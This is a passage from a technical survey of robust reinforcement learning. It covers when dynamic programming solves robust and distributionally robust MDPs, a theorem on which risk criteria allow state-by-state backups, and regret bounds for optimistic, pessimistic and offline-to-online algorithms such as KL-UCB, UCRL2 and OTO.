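The robust equation always has a solution, but it may not be the best worst-case value. *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2025) treats the problem as a game between a controller, who picks the policy, and an adversary, who picks the transitions. Each player's choices may depend on the whole history, on the current state and time, or on the current state alone. Combining these options with the shape of the set of allowed transitions and whether the controller may randomise gives 36 cases, and the equation gives the best worst-case value in 31 of them.

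Solving state by state is correct in every (s,a)-rectangular case, and for every convex s-rectangular set if the controller may randomise. It fails in five cases, all of which have s-rectangular sets and a controller who can use more information than the adversary. The set is non-convex in two of these cases, and the controller may not randomise in the other three.

Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to learning. A controller who remembers the past can learn which transitions the adversary has fixed and exploit them, but the equation omits this gain. For these cases they propose a learning policy that becomes optimal as the effective horizon 1/(1−γ) grows. Learning also helps when the rewards are unknown, as in the two-action example at the start, where one trial raised the guaranteed total from 5 to 9.5.

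### Sets that are not rectangular

A rectangular set, like separate reward balls, allows every state to take its worst-case value at once. Suppose an agent alternates between two machines, A and B, that break independently but share one calibration error δ, so their survival probabilities are 0.85 + δ and 0.85 − δ with |δ| ≤ 0.1. The agent earns 1 per step until the machine in use breaks. At γ = 0.9, backups that take the worst case in each state give a value of 3.08, because they use a survival probability of 0.75 for both machines, although no single δ makes both probabilities 0.75. The true worst case starting from A is δ = −0.1, which gives 3.96, and starting from B it is δ = +0.1.

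In dynamic programming, each state's backup minimises separately over the ambiguity set. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) show in *Tractable Robust Markov Decision Processes* that, in general, the result is correct only if one member of the set solves all of these minimisation problems at once. They prove that, if rewards may depend on the next state as well as the current state and action, only rectangular sets let a planner evaluate policies this way for all rewards.

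Dynamic programming also works for some other sets if rewards do not depend on the next state. In an r-rectangular set, every next-state distribution is a fixed mixture of r factors that vary independently. In a disease model, for example, a few biological factors may drive many transitions. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that evaluating a policy on an r-rectangular set gives the same answer as on the smallest rectangular set that contains it, so the r-rectangular set is no less conservative. By contrast, k-rectangular sets do couple the states, but a planner can solve finite-horizon problems with these sets efficiently by adding information about the past to the state, which makes the policy depend on history.

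Rectangularity also makes one policy best from every starting state, a property Grand-Clément calls uniform optimality. Under the shared reward ball of the earlier sections, the best policy can change with the starting distribution, because the penalty depends on all the occupancies together.

### Distributions over transitions

A planner may also have information about how likely different transition probabilities are. In a distributionally robust MDP, the planner considers a set of distributions over transition probabilities and chooses the policy with the highest expected return under the worst distribution in the set. Yu and Xu (2015), in *Distributionally Robust Counterpart in Markov Decision Processes*, distinguish a version in which transition probabilities are drawn afresh at every visit to a state from one in which a single draw applies throughout.

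When the parameters are drawn afresh at each visit to a state, the problem reduces to an ordinary robust MDP. Yu and Xu use Xu and Mannor's lemma that, with such draws, a policy's expected return equals its return under the mean parameters if the parameters of different states are independent. This holds because the probability of a path is a product of independent draws, and the expectation of such a product is the product of the expectations. The distributions therefore matter only through their means. For each state, the possible means form a convex and compact set, and together these sets define an s-rectangular robust MDP.

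Chen, Yu and Haskell (2018), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making*, extend the reduction to a family of sets that includes Wasserstein balls, and solve the resulting problem as a sequence of one-stage convex problems. In the machine example, the distributions in a Wasserstein ball of radius 0.05 around any reference distribution for p with mean 0.85 have means that range from 0.80 to 0.90, so the planner can use the slow setting's column in the table above.

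The lemma fails when p, the machine's chance of surviving a step, is drawn only once, as with an unknown but constant failure rate. If p is uniform between 0 and 1, the machine survives two steps with probability ¼ when p is drawn afresh at each step, but with probability ⅓, the mean of p², when one draw applies to both. Yu and Xu describe the single-draw version as attractive for statistical reasons but hard to solve.

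The single-draw version is hard even when the distribution is known. In a multi-model MDP, the planner knows the distribution over transition models and maximises the average return. With fresh draws, the planner can solve one ordinary MDP with the average transition probabilities. With a single draw, Benyamine and colleagues report that the problem is NP-hard even for two equally likely models, a result they credit to Yann Le Tallec's 2007 thesis. Delage and Mannor showed that maximising a percentile of the return is also NP-hard for general distributions.

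### The theorem on criteria

These results leave open whether any criterion between the worst case and the best case is as easy to solve as those two. Benyamine and colleagues answer this for a broad class of criteria. In their model, the rewards are known and the transition probabilities are drawn from one known distribution. Each policy's expected return is therefore random, and a criterion ρ turns the distribution of that return into a score. Taking ρ as the worst case gives robust MDPs, the best case gives optimistic MDPs, the average gives multi-model MDPs, and a quantile gives the percentile criterion.

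Their theorem has two conditions. Dynamic programming works for evaluation if the scores of every stationary policy (one that depends only on the current state) satisfy

score(s) = ρ(r̃(s) + γ Σ p̃(s′|s)·score(s′))

where r̃(s) and p̃ are the expected reward and the transition probabilities under the policy, for a given draw. It works for optimisation if the best scores satisfy the same equation with a maximum over the action probabilities. Either condition must hold in every finite discounted MDP in which the parameters of different states are independent and the set of possible transition probabilities is convex.

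Suppose that ρ depends only on the distribution of the return, is not constant, and is monotone, meaning that it never lowers the score when the return rises in some cases and falls in none. Then:

- If one draw applies throughout, ρ satisfies either condition only if it is the worst case or the best case.
- If each period has a fresh draw, ρ satisfies either condition only if it is the worst case, the best case or the average.

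All the criteria listed do satisfy both conditions, which earlier work had established. The worst and best cases here ignore outcomes of probability zero. For some common criteria the results are:

| Criterion | One draw throughout | Fresh draw each period |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case (robust) | works | works |
| Best case (optimistic) | works | works |
| Average (multi-model) | fails, NP-hard | works |
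| Quantile (percentile) | fails, NP-hard | fails, NP-hard |
| CVaR, entropic risk | fails | fails |

When ρ is monotone and both conditions hold, some stationary policy does at least as well from every starting state as any history-dependent policy. Value iteration and policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, then find such a policy. After n rounds of value iteration, the policy's shortfall is at most 2γⁿ/(1−γ) times the starting policy's. At γ = 0.9, 73 rounds are enough to reduce the shortfall to 1% of the starting policy's. For policy iteration the factor is γⁿ, and 44 rounds are enough.

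### Checking the criteria on the two-state example

Benyamine and colleagues set γ = ½ in their two-state example and draw the survival probability X uniformly between 0 and 1. With one draw throughout, the return is 1/(1 − X/2). Its average is 2 ln 2, or 1.386. Putting this score into the backup gives the average of 1 + ½·X·1.386, which is 1 + ln(2)/2, or 1.347. The two numbers differ, so the average fails. Applying other criteria to the same machine gives:

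| Criterion | Score of the return | Score after one backup |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 1 | 1 |
| Best case | 2 | 2 |
| Average, one draw | 1.386 | 1.347 |
| Average, fresh draws | 1.333 | 1.333 |
| Median, one draw | 1.333 | 1.333 |
| Equal mix of worst and best | 1.5 | 1.375 |

The last row is the Hurwicz criterion with α = ½. For general α, its score is 1 + α and the backup gives 1 + α(1+α)/2. These are equal only at α = 0 and α = 1, the worst and best cases. Fresh draws do not change this, because the worst and best possible returns stay the same. The backup therefore fails whenever 0 < α < 1, as the theorem implies, because these rules are monotone and depend only on the distribution.

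Every quantile, including the median, passes this test because the return increases with X, the only uncertain number. An example that rules out quantiles needs at least two independent sources of uncertainty.

### Why no other criterion works

The proof uses one MDP with a single action, so evaluation and optimisation coincide. From the starting state, the agent moves to a left state with probability Z and to a right state otherwise. The return from the left state is X and from the right state Y, each depending on a further uncertain transition. X, Y and Z are independent. The return from the start is γ(ZX + (1−Z)Y), but a state-by-state planner has only the scores of the two successors to work with. Dynamic programming therefore requires

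ρ(γ(ZX + (1−Z)Y)) = ρ(γ(Z·ρ(X) + (1−Z)·ρ(Y)))

When X, Y and Z are constants, this equation implies that ρ leaves constants unchanged. When only Z is constant, it implies that ρ scales with the return, so that ρ(2X) = 2ρ(X), and is additive, so that ρ(X + Y) = ρ(X) + ρ(Y) for independent returns X and Y.

These two properties already exclude most alternatives. Let X and Y be independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The 10% quantile of each is 0.1, but that of their sum is 0.447, not 0.2. The average over the worst 10% of outcomes is 0.05 for each and 0.298 for the sum. Adding either measure across states is therefore too pessimistic, because two independent returns are rarely bad together. The entropic risk measure, (1/β)·ln E[exp(βX)], is additive for independent returns, but doubling the return does not simply double the score. It gives twice the score that the original return would have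 with β doubled.

The next step uses a 2024 theorem by Xiaosheng Mu, Luciano Pomatto, Philipp Strack and Omer Tamuz: every monotone criterion that depends only on the distribution, leaves constants unchanged and is additive over independent variables is a weighted average of entropic risk measures with different β. The average return is the case β = 0, and the worst and best cases are the limits β → −∞ and β → +∞. The theorem applies to all bounded variables, but the MDP condition covers only those whose possible values form an interval. Benyamine and colleagues handle the remaining variables by adding independent uniform noise, which fills any holes in the range, and then subtracting the score of the noise.

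Scaling the return by a factor λ moves the weight at each β to λβ, but the weights must stay the same. If an interval such as β = 1 to β = 2 had positive weight, the intervals from 2 to 4, from 4 to 8 and so on would each have the same weight, and the total would be infinite. All the weight must therefore lie at −∞, 0 and +∞, so the only possible rules are mixtures of the worst case, the average and the best case.

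Setting Y = 0 in the equation and letting Z vary shows that the score of a product of independent, nonnegative variables must be the product of their scores. This rules out the mixtures. For example, let X and Z be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and give the best case weight c and the worst case weight 1 − c. X, Z and XZ all range from 0 to 1, so each has the score c. The product rule then requires c = c², so c must be 0 or 1. Repeating the calculation with the average included, and for uniform variables on other intervals, leaves only the pure best case, worst case and average criteria. The two-state example then excludes the average when one draw applies throughout.

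Benyamine and colleagues also replace monotonicity with continuity, which requires that small changes in the distribution, measured in Wasserstein distance, cause only small changes in the score. Scaling and adding up imply that the average of n independent copies of a return has the same score as one copy. As n grows, that average approaches the mean, so by continuity the score must be the mean. Under these conditions, the mean is the only criterion that can be solved state by state with fresh draws, and no criterion can be with a single draw. The worst and best cases are excluded because they are not continuous. For example, adding a tiny probability of a disaster changes the worst case completely.

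### Assumptions and ways around the theorem

The negative result is stronger because the conditions cover only convex sets and independent states, which leaves fewer MDPs in which a criterion can fail. Without these restrictions, even the worst-case and best-case criteria would fail. Using one criterion for the objective and another in the backups does not help either, because Benyamine and colleagues prove that the two must be the same for the equation to hold.

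The theorem does not rule out dynamic programming in a particular MDP, as the median shows. It also does not rule out other methods, and Benyamine and colleagues discuss three. It covers a single distribution over transitions, and they leave the extension to sets of distributions for later work.

One option is to enlarge the state, which is standard when the transitions are known and the planner cares about the risk from their randomness. For CVaR the planner adds the reward collected so far to the state, and for quantiles the current risk level. The resulting policies depend on the history. The added variable must also suit the criterion. For CVaR, adding the risk level works for evaluating a policy but fails for choosing one. Whether similar enlargements work for ambiguous transitions is an open question.

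Another approach is to build the backup into the objective with a nested risk measure, which applies ρ at every step to the current reward plus the discounted score of what follows. Dynamic programming then solves the problem by construction, but the criterion changes. In the two-state example, the nested version of the equal Hurwicz mix satisfies v = 1 + ¼v, so its value is about 1.333, while the mix of the worst and best returns is 1.5. The nested score also depends on the order in which rewards arrive, and the planner can no longer interpret it as a property of the distribution of returns.

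A planner can also adjust the policy directly by gradient steps, given an estimate of how the score changes with the policy. This works for CVaR or a multi-model average without a Bellman equation. But small steps can stop at a local optimum, as they can under the optimistic rule. The search also usually covers only stationary policies, and the best policy for CVaR or a multi-model average may depend on the history.

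### What changes when only the rewards are ambiguous

Benyamine and colleagues assume known rewards and uncertain transitions. They point out that uncertain rewards are the easier case, because values are linear in the rewards. If both are uncertain, the theorem still excludes the same criteria, since MDPs with known rewards are a special case. If only the rewards are uncertain, the probability Z of moving left is known, so the step that rules out mixtures no longer applies, and mixtures can in fact be solved state by state.

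Suppose the mean reward of each state-action pair lies in its own interval, r̂ ± w. A Hurwicz mix is then an ordinary MDP with rewards r̂ + (2α − 1)w, which a planner can solve state by state for any α. In the earlier example with a well-known action 1 (1.0 ± 0.05) and a poorly known action 2 (0.9 ± 0.5), the planner switches to action 2 once α exceeds 0.61. The average rule can also be solved state by state when the rewards are drawn only once.

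Quantile rules still cannot be solved state by state, because quantiles do not add up across independent rewards in different states. The cone program for Gaussian rewards avoids this problem by handling all states at once. Similarly, when one reward ball covers all states, the robust rule can be solved with the program over x but not with separate backups, because the states share the budget θ.

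## Guarantees while data are still being gathered

An agent that keeps acting can narrow its ambiguity set as observations arrive and choose a new policy each time. Researchers judge such an agent by its regret, the total reward it loses compared with always following the best policy. If regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, the average loss per step falls towards zero. The optimistic rule achieves this if its set shrinks at the right speed, but the robust rule generally does not.

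### Why optimism corrects itself

In the earlier case, the agent has observed action 1 a hundred times and action 2 once. After n observations, an action's confidence width (how far its true mean may plausibly lie from the estimate) is 0.5/√n, so the intervals are 1.0 ± 0.05 for action 1 and 0.9 ± 0.5 for action 2.

Suppose action 2 is actually worth 1.2. The robust rule compares the lower ends of their intervals, 0.95 for action 1 and 0.4 for action 2, and takes action 1. Each new observation narrows action 1's interval and leaves action 2's unchanged, so the agent never tries action 2 and loses 0.2 per step, or 200 over 1,000 steps. A robust planner with a plain L2 ball of radius 0.2 would take action 2 in 31% of steps and could discover its value, but only as a by-product of hedging.

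The optimistic rule compares the upper ends of the intervals, 1.05 and 1.4, and takes action 2. If that action is worth 1.2, its estimate tends to rise and the agent usually stays with it. If it is worth 0.9 and the estimate stays there, the agent returns to action 1 after 12 observations, as before, but may try action 2 again as the interval of action 1 narrows. After 25 observations, the upper end of action 2 has fallen to 1.0 while that of action 1 stays above 1.0, so the agent spends at most 24 steps on the inferior action and loses at most 2.4 in total reward.

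The general argument is short. Suppose every true mean μ(a) lies within w(a) of its estimate r̂(a). Let a be the action with the highest upper end and a* the best action. Then

μ(a*) ≤ r̂(a*) + w(a*) ≤ r̂(a) + w(a) ≤ μ(a) + 2w(a)

so the agent loses at most 2w(a) in that step. It can lose a lot only on an action with a wide interval, and taking that action narrows the interval. For the robust rule, the same reasoning with lower ends gives a loss of at most 2w(a*). That is the width of the best action, which the agent may never observe.

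If the width is c/√n, the losses on an action taken n times add up to at most 4c√n, because 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√n is at most 2√n. Over K actions and T steps, the total is at most 4c√(KT), so the average loss per step shrinks like 1/√T.

### How fast the set must shrink

If the widths stay at 0.05 and 0.5, the optimistic agent keeps taking action 2 and losing 0.1 in reward per step forever, even after thousands of observations have put that action's mean at 0.9, because its upper end remains 1.4. With the plain L2 ball, the agent never tries action 2 at any radius, so shrinking the ball as observations accumulate does not help. The width for each action has to depend on how often the agent has taken that action.

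A set can also shrink too fast. Suppose action 2 is worth 1.2 and its rewards are normal with a standard deviation of 0.5. There is an 8% chance that the single observation falls below 0.5. The upper end of the set is then below 1.0, so the agent permanently abandons the better action. *The KL-UCB Algorithm for Bounded Stochastic Bandits and Beyond* (Garivier and Cappé, 2011) reports the same pattern in simulations, with small regret in most runs but very large regret in the few where the agent underrates the best action early on.

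The usual remedy is to widen all intervals slowly over time. For rewards between 0 and 1, the upper confidence bound algorithm (UCB) uses

w = √(log t / (2n))

at step t. If the agent ignores an action, n stays the same while log t grows, so the action's upper end eventually becomes the highest again. The logarithm grows slowly enough to keep this cheap. With a slightly larger numerator than log t, Garivier and Cappé prove that UCB takes an action that is Δ worse than the best one about log(T)/(2Δ²) times in T steps.

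### KL-UCB: the best case over a divergence ball

UCB adds the same width to an observed mean of 0.5 as to one of 0.99, although rewards between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.99 can hardly vary. KL-UCB takes this into account by using the optimistic rule over a set of distributions. Cappé, Garivier and colleagues (2013), in *Kullback-Leibler upper confidence bounds for optimal sequential allocation*, give its general form. At each step the agent scores an action that it has taken n times by

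the highest mean of any Q with KL(Q̂,Q) ≤ f(t)/n

and takes the action with the highest score. Here Q̂ is the observed reward distribution of that action, and f(t) is roughly log t. Each action has its own KL ball, whose radius shrinks as the agent takes that action.

The order of the two distributions matters. The KL balls earlier limit KL(Q,Q̂), which is infinite if Q gives weight to a reward that nobody has observed. An action that had paid nothing in its first five trials would then have a best case of zero. KL-UCB limits KL(Q̂,Q), which allows unobserved rewards. For a reward that is either 0 or 1, with a success rate of p in the data and q under Q, it equals

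d(p,q) = p log(p/q) + (1−p) log((1−p)/(1−q))

At step 100, after five failures and no successes, the best-case success rate is 0.60, so the agent may try the action again.

Suppose an action has succeeded in half of its trials by step 100, and f(t) = log t. The condition d(0.5,q) ≤ log(100)/n then simplifies to 4q(1−q) ≥ 100^(−2/n), so the best case is

q = ½ + ½√(1 − 100^(−2/n))

KL-UCB gives an upper bound of 0.89 after 10 trials and 0.65 after 100. UCB gives 0.98 and 0.65, so the two nearly agree after many trials, but they differ more when the observed mean is near 0 or 1. For an observed mean of 0.9 after 100 trials, KL-UCB gives 0.97 and UCB gives 1.05, which is higher than the mean can be.

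UCB is an optimistic rule over a KL ball. The divergence between two normal distributions with standard deviation ½ and means Δ apart is 2Δ². Setting this equal to log(t)/n and solving for Δ gives the UCB width, so UCB treats bounded rewards as if they were normal.

For rewards that are 0 or 1, no algorithm that performs acceptably on all problems can explore much less than KL-UCB does. In 1985 Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved a lower limit on how often any such algorithm must take an inferior action. Cappé and colleagues explain the limit with a short calculation. Let K be the smallest divergence from the inferior action's distribution to any distribution whose mean exceeds that of the best action. The probability that such a distribution would produce n rewards resembling those of the inferior action is about exp(−nK). An agent that wrongly dismisses the best action may lose reward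 in all T steps, so it must keep the probability of this mistake to about 1/T. Setting exp(−nK) = 1/T gives n = log(T)/K, which is about how often KL-UCB takes the inferior action.

With success rates of 0.9 and 0.8, K is d(0.8, 0.9) = 0.044. Over 5,000 steps, the leading term is 192 trials of the inferior action for KL-UCB and 426 for UCB. Garivier and Cappé prove that KL-UCB also has a better bound than UCB for any rewards between 0 and 1, not only for successes and failures.

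### UCRL2: optimism in a full MDP

With several states the agent must also learn the transition probabilities, and it may need many steps to reach the state that it wants to explore. UCRL2, the algorithm of Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, extends optimism to this case. It maximises the average reward per step over a long run, without discounting, and assumes rewards between 0 and 1. Let S and A be the numbers of states and of actions, and δ the probability of failure that the user accepts. The agent works in episodes:

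1. At the start of an episode, at step t, the agent counts how often it has taken each action in each state. From the n visits to a pair (s,a) it computes the average reward and the observed frequency of each next state.
2. It treats as possible every MDP whose mean rewards lie within √(7 log(2SAt/δ)/(2n)) of these averages, and whose next-state distributions lie within an L1 distance of √(14 S log(2At/δ)/n) of these frequencies.
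3. It finds a policy that is within 1/√t of the highest average reward that any policy can earn in any of these MDPs.
4. It follows this policy until it has visited some pair as often within the episode as in all earlier episodes together. Then it starts a new episode.

The set in step 2 is (s,a)-rectangular, so the agent can carry out step 3 by dynamic programming, using a method Jaksch and colleagues call extended value iteration. Each backup takes the highest plausible reward and shifts probability towards the most valuable next state, with much the same sorting procedure described earlier. For an L1 distance of d, it can shift a probability of up to d/2.

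The bound depends on the diameter D. For any two states, take the policy that gets from one to the other fastest on average. D is the longest of these average travel times. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of UCRL2 is at most

34 · D · S · √(A·T·log(T/δ))

The proof follows the one-state argument. As long as the true MDP is in the set, the optimistic policy's predicted average reward is at least the best true average reward, up to 1/√t. The agent can therefore lose at most the gap between predicted and actual reward, which comes from the widths of the rewards and the transitions. The loss from an error in the transitions is at most the difference in value between states. This difference is at most D, because an agent in a poor state can reach a good one in D steps on average and misses at most a reward of 1 in each. The widths shrink like 1/√n, so their sum over all visits is of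 order √(SAT). The transition widths add a factor of √S, which gives a bound of order D·S·√(AT).

The rule for ending episodes keeps their number below about SA·log₂(8T/(SA)), which matters because each change of policy can add up to D to the regret. The widths still stay up to date, since no count more than doubles within an episode, apart from first visits.

Jaksch and colleagues also prove that for every algorithm there is some MDP in which its regret is at least 0.015·√(DSAT). UCRL2's regret bound therefore grows with T at the best possible rate, but it is larger than this lower bound by a factor of about √(DS). Its constants are also large, so with S = 10, A = 4, D = 10 and δ = 0.05, it exceeds the trivial limit of T until about 1.1 billion steps. At step 10,000, the L1 limit in step 2 excludes no transition probabilities for a state-action pair with fewer than 500 visits, and the average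 pair has 250.

A set that only shrinks is also a problem if the MDP changes, because old observations make the agent confident in the wrong model. Jaksch and colleagues handle up to ℓ − 1 changes by restarting UCRL2 from scratch at steps i³/ℓ² for i = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Regret then grows as T^(2/3) instead of √T.

### The best current bounds

Later work replaces D with the span, the largest difference in long-run total reward between two starting states under the best policy. The span is never larger than D and can be much smaller. The best possible regret is of order √(span·SAT), up to logarithms. Boone and Zhang (2024), in *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs*, gave the first algorithm that reaches this order in polynomial time without knowing the span beforehand. It can use the same set of MDPs as UCRL2, but it also learns from the data how much the values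 of states can differ and uses this to limit how much the optimistic transitions may raise a backup. Boone and Zhang conclude that the choice of set matters little, although earlier researchers had mostly tried to improve the bound by tightening the set.

Their bound reaches the optimal order only after span¹⁰·S⁴⁰·A²⁰ steps. Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs*, greatly reduce this number with an algorithm called FOCUS. Instead of searching a set of MDPs, it adds a bonus to the estimated value of each state-action pair, and the bonus depends on how much the value of the next state varies. In a deterministic MDP, its regret is nearly constant in T. The last column of the table gives the number of steps before the optimal order applies, ignoring constants and logarithms, when S = 10, A = 4 and the span is 10.

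| Algorithm | Regret for large T | Needs to know the span | Steps before the optimal order applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCRL2 (Jaksch and colleagues) | D·S·√(AT) | no | never |
| PMEVI-DT (Boone and Zhang) | √(span·SAT) | no | about 10⁶² |
| FOCUS (Zamir and colleagues) | √(span·SAT) | yes | 40,000 |
| FOCUS (Zamir and colleagues) | √(span·SAT) | no | 400,000 |

Zamir and colleagues prove that if an algorithm does not know the span, its regret bound must contain an extra term of at least span²·SA, up to logarithmic factors.

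Researchers have solved the problem more completely when the agent plays K episodes of H steps each and the environment resets in between. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) reviews these results. UCBVI, a 2017 algorithm, also adds a bonus to each backup, and its regret reaches the optimal order √(SAH³K) once K exceeds about S³AH³. With S = 10, A = 4 and H = 10, that is 4 million episodes. A newer algorithm, MVP, reaches the optimal order for every K, up to logarithmic factors, and finds a policy within ε of the best after about SAH³/ε² episodes. An agent that could sample any state-action pair at will would need about as many observations, so having to travel to the states it wants to explore adds almost nothing to the number the agent needs.

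These results concern small MDPs in which the agent can count its visits to every state. Chen, Chi and colleagues write in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that sharp results exist only in relatively basic settings. Algorithms that first estimate a model of the MDP reach the optimal order whether the agent explores, samples at will or learns from fixed data. It remains open whether algorithms that save memory by not estimating a model can do the same in every regime.

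### When some data already exist

An agent often starts with records of past decisions and then acts for a limited time. In the running example, 11 more trials of action 2 reduce total reward by 1.1 if the action is worth 0.9. If it is worth 1.2, the agent gains 0.2 in every step from then on. With one step left, however, the agent cannot use what it learns.

Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025), in *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning*, study this problem with one state and K actions. They compare UCB with its cautious counterpart, the lower confidence bound algorithm (LCB), which takes the action whose interval has the highest lower end. LCB is the robust rule with a separate interval for each action. They measure regret against the best action, and also against the logging policy, which takes each action as often as it appears in the past records, because a new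 policy that does worse than the logging policy leaves whoever deploys it worse off.

LCB does well over short horizons. Sentenac and colleagues use the highest lower end that each action has had so far, so lower ends never fall and the agent always repeats its first choice. If the records contain mᵢ observations of action i and m in total, LCB's regret against the logging policy is at most about Σ√mᵢ/m per step, ignoring logarithmic factors. In the running example this is 11/101, or 0.11. The corresponding bound for UCB in the first step is 1/√(min mᵢ) = 1, because UCB may take the action with only one observation. Over long horizons UCB does better, because its worst-case regret against the best action grows like √(KT), while LCB's grows in proportion to T.

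Their algorithm, OTO, switches between the two using an exploration budget. Let β be twice the average confidence width over the recorded data, which is 0.109 in the running example. The benchmark is the lower end of LCB's first choice minus αβ, where α is a tuning parameter. With α = 1 the benchmark is 0.95 − 0.109 = 0.841. The agent computes its budget in each round as follows:

- For each earlier round in which it followed UCB, and for the UCB action it is now considering, it adds the lower end of the action minus the benchmark. This is negative for a poorly known action.
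- For each earlier round in which it followed LCB, and for each round still to come, it adds αβ.

If the total is positive, the agent follows UCB, and otherwise LCB. Since future rounds count towards the budget, an agent with a long horizon can explore at once. In the first round of the running example the budget is (0.4 − 0.841) + 0.109·(T − 1), which is positive from T = 6. If the estimate of action 2 stays at 0.9, the number of times the agent tries action 2 depends on the horizon:

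| Horizon T | Trials of action 2 under OTO | Under UCB | Under LCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 10 | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| 20 | 10 | 11 | 0 |
| 30 | 11 | 11 | 0 |

Sentenac and colleagues prove that after t rounds OTO's regret against the logging policy is at most t(1 + α)β. Its regret against the best action is at most a bound close to UCB's plus a term proportional to K/(αβ), up to logarithms. A larger α brings OTO closer to UCB, and α = 0 makes it identical to LCB. In their experiments, α between 0.1 and 1 worked best. If the agent does not know the horizon, it assumes a short one and doubles that estimate each time the number of rounds exceeds it, which weakens the first bound to t(1 + 2α)β.

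*Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Bandits* (Chandak, Kitamura and Tan, 2026) extends the budget to linear bandits, in which each action is a vector of d features. Observing one action then gives information about the others, and the regret depends on d instead of the number of actions. An MDP with known transitions has this structure if we count each deterministic policy as an action, because a policy's return r·x is linear in its occupancy vector x. But the algorithm evaluates every action in every round, which is impractical with millions of policies. It also doesn't count future rounds toward the budget, so the agent may have to build up its budget through cautious choices before it can explore. Chandak and colleagues prove that the cautious choice is worse than the average of the recorded data by at most an amount that shrinks like d/√m.

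### Learning a robust policy by acting

OTO and its linear version assume that the recorded data come from the environment in which the agent will act. This may not hold for a robot that trains in a simulator and then works in a factory, because the transition probabilities may differ between the two. More practice in the simulator reduces sampling error but not any difference between the simulator and the factory.

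*ORVIT*, described earlier, adds an exploration bonus to robust value estimates, making them optimistic about sampling error but pessimistic about how transition probabilities may shift after training. The agent trains in episodes of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1. For each step, state and action, the shifted transition probabilities may be any distribution within a divergence σ of the training ones. Regret is the shortfall in worst-case value, although the agent never experiences the worst case during training.

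Suppose a machine has an estimated probability of 0.85 of still running after a step, and is worth 5 if it is running and 0 if it is not. The χ² divergence for a change from p to q is Σ(q−p)²/p, and limiting it to σ = 0.05 lets the probability fall to 0.77. The expected value of the next state then falls from 4.25 to 3.85. A bonus of one standard error adds 0.18 after 100 observations and 0.018 after 10,000, while the deduction of 0.40 for the shift does not shrink with more data.

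For K episodes, the paper states these regret bounds, up to logarithms:

- χ² sets: √(H⁴(1+σ)SAK)
- KL sets: √(H⁴·exp(2H²)·SAK/(P_min·σ²))

The KL bound assumes that every possible transition has a probability of at least P_min. This assumption matters because rare transitions can be much more likely in the worst case. At the radii in the paper's experiments, a transition with a training probability of 0.1% can reach 3.7% in the KL set (σ = 0.1) and 0.8% in the χ² set (σ = 0.05). The agent therefore has to know the value of a state that it reaches only once in a thousand attempts during training.

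The paper also proves lower bounds for both sets and calls the algorithms near-optimal. For KL sets, they are near-optimal only in their dependence on S, A and K. The upper bound has a factor of exp(2H²), which is about 10⁸⁷ at H = 10, while the lower bound has no exponential factor.

The χ² result has a different weakness. Its regret bound cannot hold for every radius and horizon. Earlier algorithms assumed either a special structure, such as a known fail state, or a limit on how much more often the worst case visits a state than training does. *ORVIT* claims to need neither. Consider a path on which each step continues with probability 1/(1+σ) in training and otherwise leads to a better state. The χ² ball of radius σ allows the path to continue with certainty, so in the worst case the agent always reaches the end. In training it gets there in only a fraction (1+σ)^(−h) of episodes, where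 h is the length of the path. Suppose the agent has two actions at the end, one paying 1 and the other 0. With σ = 1 and h = 60, it would need about 10¹⁸ episodes to see the end once. Until then it can only guess, so its regret grows in proportion to K, and the stated bound has no term for this.

At σ = 0.05 and H = 80, the largest values in the χ² experiments, the agent would reach the end of such a path about once in 50 episodes. The experiments therefore do not test this weakness. They use two small tasks, a gambling problem with 20 states and a 4×4 grid of ice with holes. *ORVIT* had lower worst-case regret than UCBVI, which does not account for the shift and so optimizes a different objective. It also needed fewer episodes than ORBIT, an earlier robust algorithm, to reach the same accuracy.

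## Guarantees when the data are fixed

The optimistic rule can correct its mistakes only while new data arrive, so it cannot do so when the data are fixed. Whether the robust rule is better in that case depends on how we judge the planner. The robust rule gives the most reliable forecasts, but it does not always yield the most reward, and a planner with many records from an unchanging source gains almost nothing from it.

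### Forecasts that rarely disappoint

In a one-stage problem, the planner picks a decision x, a random scenario occurs, and the reward depends on both. Each of the n records shows one scenario, so the planner can calculate the reward any decision would have earned in that scenario. The one-stage version of the nominal rule is the empirical optimum, the decision with the highest average reward over the records.

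Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017), in *From Data to Decisions*, define out-of-sample disappointment as the probability that a decision's true expected reward falls short of its forecast. (They use costs, so the signs here are reversed.) If the forecast is the sample average and the planner fixed the decision in advance, this probability approaches one half as n grows, because the average becomes as likely to be too high as too low. Choosing the decision with the highest estimate makes disappointment more likely, through the optimizer's curse. If two decisions are equally good and their estimates have independent normal errors, the higher estimate is too high with probability ¾. More data shrink the error but do not change that probability.

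Van Parys and colleagues look for the least cautious forecast whose disappointment falls at least as fast as e^(−rn), whatever the true distribution, for a rate r that the planner sets. For a finite number of scenarios they prove that one forecast is best for every possible dataset:

forecast for x = the lowest expected reward of x under any Q with KL(Q̂,Q) ≤ r

The planner then takes the decision with the highest forecast. This is the robust rule, even though the forecast could have been any continuous function of the observed frequencies. The KL ball has the same form as in KL-UCB, so it includes distributions that put probability on outcomes nobody has observed. For example, if a reward is 0 or 1 and every record shows a 1, the forecast is e^(−r), or about 0.95 at r = 0.05.

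The proof uses Sanov's theorem, by which n records drawn from a true distribution Q look like Q̂ with probability about exp(−n·KL(Q̂,Q)). The forecast can disappoint only if the true Q lies outside the ball, where KL(Q̂,Q) > r, and such records appear with probability at most about e^(−rn). Suppose another forecast is higher for some dataset Q̂. Then it exceeds the true value under some Q strictly inside the ball, at a divergence r₂ < r. Records that look like Q̂ arise from this Q with probability about e^(−r₂n), so the other forecast disappoints too often.

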